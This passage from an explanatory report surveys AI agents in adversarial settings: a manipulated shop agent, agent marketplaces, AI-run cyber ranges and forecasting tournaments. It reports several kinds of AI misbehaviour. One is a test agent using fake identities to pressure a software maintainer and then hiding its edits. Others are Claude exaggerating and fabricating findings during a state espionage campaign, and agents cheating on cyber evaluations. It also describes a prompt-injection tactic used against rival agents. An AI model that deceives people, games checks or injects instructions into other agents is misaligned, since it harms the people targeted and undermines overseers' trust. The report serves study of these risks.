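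Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius when the same story could fool both.

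Employees found new ways to trick the agents. One proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted one way. Claudius believed the claim, and after further confusion announced that an employee named Mihir was now the actual chief executive.

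Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the agents in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The newsroom was a better test of resistance to manipulation than the later months in Anthropic's office. Staff there had begun to tire of asking for discounts, and an agent can seem to become more robust simply because people stop attacking it.

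Andon Labs later opened a boutique in San Francisco in April 2026, with an AI manager, a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Ordinary shoppers are probably less interested in tricking the manager than Anthropic's staff were, so the boutique mainly tests the AI's ability to run a business.

### Was Claudius unable to bargain, or just too nice?

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training its models to be helpful. Claudius tended to treat customers as a friend would, even when they were plainly trying to get something for nothing. If so, the failures are weak evidence of what a model can do against opponents. The models that played wolves and nuclear powers were ruthless when the game called for it.

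Claudius's record in the first phase fits this explanation. It refused requests for sensitive items and instructions on making harmful substances, even though the same employees were pressing it. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but nobody had trained Claudius to refuse discounts. Anthropic has suggested that later models could learn from rewards for sound business decisions.

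It is hard to decide what to reward in training. A shopkeeper who refuses every unusual request will avoid being cheated but also turn away the customer offering $100 for a $15 six-pack. Warm agents earned more in the MIT competition because they closed more deals, so training an agent to be tougher could also reduce its earnings. The right response depends on whether the person asking is honest, which the agent may never find out.

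There is also no settled standard for how hard an agent should bargain on someone's behalf. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, October 2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Agents that trade for their users

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company recruited 69 employees in December 2025 to have agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the employees exchanged the actual goods at the end.

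The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

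People with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Like the woman with the bicycle, they could see the price they got but not the better deal they had missed. Users who can't recognise a bad deal won't complain about it, so a company that trains its agents on customer satisfaction would learn little about how well they bargain.

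Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. This seems to conflict with *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where instructions about patience largely determined who gained. The results probably differ because telling an agent how much a delay matters changes which offers it should accept, while telling it to be tough may change only its tone. For example, one Project Deal agent spoke throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, as its user had asked, but it still had to agree on a price for the bicycle.

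### Instructions planted by outsiders

Customers tricked Claudius by talking to it. An outsider can also hide instructions in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a supplier's offer. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both its user's instructions and everyone else's text as words, and may follow instructions from the wrong source. If a supplier's brochure contained an order to reveal the buyer's budget, a human buyer would ignore the order, but an agent might obey it.

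In the MIT competition, the agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. A bicycle seller who learns the buyer's limit this way can hold out for $99. The other agents' satisfaction ratings put the agent in the bottom 4%, which kept it from winning overall. Its designer worked for a company that provides AI negotiation to large corporations, so the method may already be known in business.

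The agent with the best combined results prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing its strategy. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. At least in this competition, these safeguards didn't prevent an agent from bargaining well.

When a test of resistance to planted instructions uses the same attacks on every new model, a fall in the attacks' success rate may mean only that models have learned to recognise those attacks. As with the patched versions of KataGo, a real attacker can switch to new ones.

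An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% reduces that to about 10%, but an attacker who makes a thousand attempts raises it back to about 63%. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than this calculation suggests.

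Limiting what a deceived agent can do is therefore safer, and it was also the more effective defence in the AutoDojo tests. In Project Vend's second phase, Claudius still had to ask a person before making a purchase. An inventory system that showed Claudius the cost of each item made losses less likely, but a persuasive customer could still talk Claudius into selling below cost. Checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have prevented this, though it would also have blocked a sensible clearance sale.

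### Which weaknesses lasted into 2026

Many of the failures in 2025 were plain mistakes. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. Such mistakes seem to have become less common in Anthropic's trials. Better tools and procedures helped, as did better models. Anthropic never trained a model specifically to keep a shop, so at least some of the improvement probably came from general progress.

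Weaker agents have continued to do worse in negotiations. Stanford HAI reported that weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than sellers in negotiations between equally strong agents. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) again found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

In Project Swap, employees in six offices gave away books through agents that had chatted with them for about five minutes. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because the agents didn't know enough about what people wanted. When Anthropic asked them to rank ten books for their users, they put 61% of pairs in the same order as the user did, compared with 50% for guessing. A longer interview might solve this problem, but more bargaining skill wouldn't.

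It is less clear how much agents have improved at resisting manipulation. The newsroom test used models from 2025, so it doesn't measure how easily reporters could trick a current one. Anthropic's staff went from simple requests for discounts to more elaborate tricks, which suggests that the easiest tricks had become less effective.

New problems appear when agents deal mainly with other agents. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt because the agents coordinated badly, even though no one set out to cheat them. Financial pressure also changed which tools the agents chose, and the options for recovering the money were often harmful. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, but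 struggle when they must treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals. A manufacturer and its supplier have that kind of relationship for the three years of their contract.

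## Attack campaigns on simulated company networks

Claudius had to cope with people who wanted to take advantage of it, whereas an agent attacking a computer network has to get past people who want to keep it out. During 2026 the best agents went from occasionally completing a long attack on a simulated company network to succeeding in every attempt that wasn't cut short. But nobody was defending those networks, and agents did much worse in the few experiments that included a defender.

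### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI agents can carry out attacks without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to rely on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a target system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly, so AISI began building whole networks with several kinds of computer.

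On a range, the agent gets a goal, such as taking control of the company's systems, and has to plan, move through many machines and recover when something fails. The same attack might take a skilled person days. Researchers can restart the attack as often as they like and measure exactly how far the agent got, which they can't do with a war or a real negotiation. Although most ranges have no defenders, this makes them the closest measured case to a long campaign against defenders.

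### From 1.7 steps to a hardened network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, along a route deliberately left open. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best single run completed 22 steps, but those would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack.

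In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, as many as the best earlier run, and estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model had finished twice as often. That version also solved "Cooling Tower", a range based on industrial control systems, where the best models in February had averaged fewer than 1.5 of 7 steps.

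AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range had no planted attack route. AISI announced the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
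|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

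*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The model's twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time.

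The models' methods also surprised AISI. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. A model can qualify as "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. AISI considers that its results support this rating for both Astra models.

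Some hacking tasks are still too hard for these models even without an opponent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

### Hardened is not the same as defended

A hardened network has strong protections set up in advance. Zero Energy, for example, signed or encrypted its internal traffic, kept a separate workstation for administrators, and ran automated protection software on its machines. An actively defended network also has people or agents who look for intruders and respond, such as by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a stolen password. A failed attempt on a hardened network only wastes the attacker's time, but on an actively defended one it may also reveal the attack, and the network may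 have changed an hour later.

AISI's earlier ranges carried no penalty for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had no security team and no human or AI responding to incidents. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the Zero Energy test therefore doesn't show whether either Astra model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

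A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models still had no login details, but AISI treats them as attackers who already have a foothold. It plans to test the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

Several other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, one of Windows' built-in protections didn't work in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways to break in. However, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

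### Why a static network is still a checkable task

Zero Energy has more in common with rewriting the deleted log-merging code than with a campaign against an enemy. A program can confirm whether the agent controls the research systems. Every run starts from the same state, and nobody changes the network to stop the agent. A developer could run 32 attempts side by side and train a model on the results.

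Even so, the results refute some forms of the proposed limit. In 23 completed runs, the two Astra models never got permanently stuck, although Barak and Edelman calculated that success becomes very rare over hundreds of steps if each step carries some risk of a dead end. The results also show that the models did not merely follow a trail left by the designers, and that agents trained on checkable tasks can do more than repeat known techniques.

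The claim about adaptive opponents is still untested. An agent can recover from a mistake on a static network because its other options remain open. Against a defender, one mistake can eliminate many of those options at once, and even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack.

Even when the goal is clear, the verifier can be wrong. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so researchers need to check how an agent reached its goal as well as whether it did.

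### Networks with a defender on duty

An exercise with human attackers gives some idea of what active defence adds. A red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked two American organisations at the same time, with their permission, using the same methods. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how staff at one organisation caught the first intrusion and disconnected the affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the attackers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

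Yet The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the red team eventually took over both networks. An alert security team can contain an intrusion without stopping the whole campaign. The exercise also shows that some real networks are similar to AISI's ranges because their security teams don't react.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender, a comparison AISI hasn't yet published. The defender could tighten security, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. On the smaller open-source networks, they tried three arrangements: one defender at a bottleneck, a separate defender on every machine, or a single defender in charge of all the machines.

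| Simulated network | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Captured every target | Captured none, under the best arrangement |
| 30 machines | Captured every target | Captured none, under the best arrangement |
| Military intelligence exercise | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Company network | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over 45% fewer, and progressed three times more slowly |

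These large differences suggest that a high score on an undefended range can greatly overstate what an agent would achieve against defenders. But attacks on the first two networks lasted only 60 minutes, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. The experiments also predate both Astra models. And the defenders began by tightening security, so part of their success came from that rather than from responding to the attacker.

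The attackers also had no chance to train against these defenders. KataGo's developers stopped every known attack on their program, but a newly trained adversary found another. Attackers trained against these defenders might also find attacks that work.

This experiment complicates the case for the proposed limit because the defender was also an AI agent facing an opponent. When the attacker failed, another language model had succeeded in an adversarial environment. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time, and the two sides' performance did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Such results show that an opponent makes the task harder, but they don't show that AI agents handle opponents worse than people do.

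A second defender in the study used alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. On the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model did. But it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system, and the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as it had with no defender.

### Campaigns against real targets

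In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

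Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its claims. On a simulated network, a program can confirm that the agent has reached its goal. In a real campaign, a spy has no such program to establish whether a stolen document is valuable, so that part of the task can't be verified in the same way.

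The low number of confirmed intrusions is weaker evidence. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the other targets had security teams that stopped the attack, and some attempts may have failed because Claude found no way in. Anthropic itself also detected the operation, by noticing the sustained activity on its own service. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. An attacker running a downloaded model would avoid monitoring by the model's developer.

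In another case, agents dealt with people who could refuse them. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, though nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions.

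In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer still refused to approve the code. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened the code only in a secure, isolated environment.

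The agent adapted when people resisted it, but they still prevailed. AISI's own defences were slower. The activity began on July 25, and its security monitoring caught it on July 28. Staff then shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. These are only a few events under unusual conditions, and AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

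Criminals are also using agents more. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks did change in speed, scale, persistence and cost. This is evidence that agents are useful against organisations that neglect basic security, but it is not much evidence of how they would perform against an alert opponent.

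### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can use the same models and have some advantages, since they can search their own systems without hiding and fix weaknesses before anyone attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues go further and argue that defenders' improvements will match attackers'. Their results don't establish this, because the researchers didn't follow the two sides through successive generations of models.

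The best evidence that AI can help defenders comes from finding flaws. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month in which nine British government organisations used AI to examine their public code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. AISI ran a similar two-week exercise on a test version of its own research platform and found and fixed several real problems.

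Both exercises were checkable in the same sense as Zero Energy, since an expert could confirm that a flaw existed and nobody was resisting the search. But the models produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, and each real flaw then had to go through the normal repair process.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let its agent try something that might crash a server, but a company that does the same risks its business. The small defender that locked itself out of the network shows why a company might hesitate.

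Developers can try to offset this by giving defenders their best models first. OpenAI, for example, offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber restrictions only to approved security users, according to Thesis9. But the head start may be short. AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

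In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing hundreds of newly discovered flaws in a single update, but experts had seen no corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at a far larger scale.

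## Forecasting tournaments as a test of judgement

An agent attacking a simulated network finds out within seconds whether a command worked, but a forecaster who puts the chance of a ceasefire by March at 30% may have to wait until March to learn whether there was one. She can't look up the answer or test her forecast the way a programmer tests code, so she has to judge which evidence matters, how often similar events have happened before, and whether this case is different.

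Unlike most negotiations, a forecast can eventually be checked against a clear outcome. Researchers can therefore compare AI systems with people on the same questions, and later train models on the answers. A single outcome is very weak evidence of skill, since an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten, but the average score over a hundred questions is a reasonable measure. By that measure, the best AI systems were far behind professional forecasters in mid-2025 and roughly level with them a year later.

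### The head-to-head score

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, regularly compares a team of AI bots with a team of professionals. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are those the teams gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the bots gave an event a 60% chance and the professionals gave it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70) = −15.4. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 40% and 30%, and the bots score 100 × ln(0.40/0.30) = +28.8.

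If 70% was the right probability, the bots lose about 2 points a question on average, and if 60% was right they gain about 2. A team therefore does best by stating the probability it believes. An average of −20 is a large deficit, since bots that said 50% every time the professionals correctly said 80% would average about −19.

The scoring penalises overconfidence heavily. If the bots give an event a 99% chance and the professionals give it 90%, the bots gain 9.5 points when it happens and lose 230 when it doesn't, so one such miss cancels the gains from 24 successes.

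### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the programme behind this comparison, in which developers enter bots for a share of $175,000 in prizes a year and professionals chosen by Metaculus answer some of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. These included what the average American petrol price would be in April and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

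Ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranked the bots on the other questions and picked the ten best for its bot team, so no bot could get onto the team through lucky answers to the questions used to compare the teams. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

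| Season | Bot team's average score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they were equally good. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so the professionals may still have led by a few points. The small improvement from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance.

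The professionals looked better when Metaculus ranked every bot and professional individually. They took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Their discussions may explain part of the difference between the individual and team comparisons, because each professional's forecast already drew on the work of the other nine. The tie also applies only to the best bots, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

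### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone and ranks people and bots together on topical questions published each week for a season. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own research, reports that a simple bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that this was the first time an AI had won.

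The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) notes that a season has only about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. With hundreds of entrants, the winner has probably been lucky as well as skilled. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and had an interest in taking them more seriously. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in August, when bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup.

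### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a price or a crowd's estimate already exists.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the start-up Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in that comparison. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often concern one-off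 events and can't be answered just by looking up data.

The human forecasts dated from July 2024, and the institute warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as they age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that two-year-old forecasts were a poor standard for judging systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its more serious objection was that the benchmark shows forecasters the market price, so a model that mostly repeats the price gets credit for the judgement of the people who set it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

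Dominus (2026) calculated how much that credit is worth in *The Copier Line*. The benchmark reports accuracy on an index where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Index score, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
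| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The simple models that weren't given the market price did hardly better than predicting 50% every time. Giving them the price helped, but they would have done better still by repeating it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

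That test was a little unfair to the forecasters, because they had seen a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the benchmark compares them with the more accurate price on the due date. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than someone who copied the older price. The questions left little room for improvement, since about half had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

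The criticism weakens the case for most of the leaderboard much more than for the leaders. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat the market, both in tests without the correction. Dominus thinks the uncorrected tests are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. But the superforecasters had only 57 market questions with known outcomes, and no AI entry answered the same ones. The claim that Cassi is as good as the superforecasters therefore relies on comparing each with the market on different questions. Metaculus's tie is better evidence because both teams answered the same questions in the same weeks.

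### How forecasting bots work

The best bots combine a general-purpose language model with software that organises its work. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. The model splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It searches the news and other sources, reads what it finds and searches again for what is missing.
3. It works out a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past.
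4. Several models, or several runs of one model, each make a forecast.
5. The program combines these forecasts, for example by taking the median.
6. It corrects for the bot's past errors and limits extreme probabilities.

The correction in the last step is usually Platt scaling. It converts a probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies the result by one number, adds another, and converts back to a probability. Past forecasts determine the two numbers. If events that a bot puts at 80% happen 86% of the time, multiplying the log-odds by 1.3 would correct that forecast. The limit on extreme probabilities protects the bot from the 230-point loss described above, which could come from a single misread article.

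*AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that this supporting software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. It isn't expensive. In autumn 2025, the 15 best bots in a survey of developers cost around $1.40 per question, and hobbyists often finish near the top.

De Neufville thinks the bots' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. A model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic, published as PDFs by Ethiopia's election board, to answer one Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another about the Pope's travels. De Neufville still considers AI judgement generally worse than human judgement, but he now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long.

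If he is right, these tournaments test judgement less directly than they seem to. A bot that finds forty comparable elections needs less of a feel for politics than a person who remembers three. This still matters for the proposed limit, because an agent can sometimes make up for a lack of judgement by doing more research. Research wouldn't help much when the answer depends on something the agent can't look up, such as a supplier's private intentions.

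### Training on the past

The training method in the first section needs many attempts at the same task and a quick score for each. Forecasting can meet both needs if the trainer uses questions about past events whose outcomes the model doesn't know. The program can score each forecast immediately, and the model can try the same question many times because a forecast doesn't change the event.

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* gives a recipe of this kind. The model makes 32 forecasts on each of 1,024 questions with known answers, and goes through the set twice. The reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average reward only by stating its true belief. One such rule is the negative of the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.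 A forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Chance makes this reward much noisier than a coding test. If an event happens, the highest of the 32 forecasts gets the best reward, even if a lower one was more sensible. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* argues that this isn't a fundamental obstacle, because the errors average out over many questions. Language models already learn to predict the next word despite the same problem, since that word is sometimes a typo.

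In a forecasting tournament, it is hard to get enough good questions and to keep the answers secret. A model may have read about the event in its original training, or may find an article written after it when searching. *Curating the Future* (2026) addresses both problems by generating questions automatically from daily news and letting the model search only a stored archive. The resulting small model, OpenForecaster-8B, matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. Its probabilities also became more reliable on other kinds of test.

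Leaked answers have made some earlier claims of superhuman forecasting unreliable. One 2024 system seemed slightly more accurate than Metaculus's human crowd on 177 old questions, but the result didn't hold up on a different set. Tournaments on events that haven't happened yet are stronger evidence because there are no answers to leak.

The bots that caught up with the professionals probably owed little to this kind of training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, by the forecasting start-up Mantic, reports that the most successful approach had until then been to give an ordinary model good research tools. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Mantic has since trained an open model to forecast, and it matched Gemini 3 Pro on old questions.

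### Has AI outdone trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, which is consistent with a tie. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions, but the evidence for "beat" comes mainly from the Cup, and the two team comparisons in 2026 found no significant difference. I think the prediction has held so far, but by a much smaller margin than in 2025.

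If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that chance keeps anyone from forecasting much better than skilled people, the bots should stay level with the professionals in the coming seasons. The current tie doesn't show whether they will, because bots on course to overtake the professionals would also draw level first. De Neufville gives one reason to expect the bots to overtake them. Bots still can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misuse probability and sometimes miss connections that people would notice. If they are level with professionals despite these flaws, they should pull ahead as developers fix them.

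De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. The bots may therefore have matched people who had AI help, which would be a greater achievement than matching people without it.

*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) describes a different test against trained people, in which the start-up Samaya did better than Wall Street's estimates of company earnings in 40 cases out of 50. That would be very unlikely if each case were a coin toss. But companies report earnings above analysts' estimates more often than below them, so a program could win more than half the time by raising every estimate slightly. A stronger test would compare Samaya with that rule.

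The bots' rapid improvement is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the proposed limit, in which current methods can't overcome it. They went from −20 to a tie in about a year on questions that take weeks or months to check, apparently without much special training. The weak version is harder to judge because no common scale exists for comparing progress in forecasting with progress in programming. The best bots, at least, improved faster than Metaculus expected. In its May 2026 review, Metaculus still described the professionals as well ahead and projected that simple bots would overtake them around June 2027.

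### What tournament questions leave out

A tournament has to publish results, so most of its questions resolve within a few months. Governments and companies often need forecasts five or ten years ahead, and nobody yet knows whether the bots' skill at short-range questions extends that far. Training on past events is of little help, because five-year questions with known answers are only a fair exercise for a model whose training data ends at least five years ago, and current models are trained on a great deal of later text. Testing models on new five-year questions would take until 2031, by which time the models would be long out of date.

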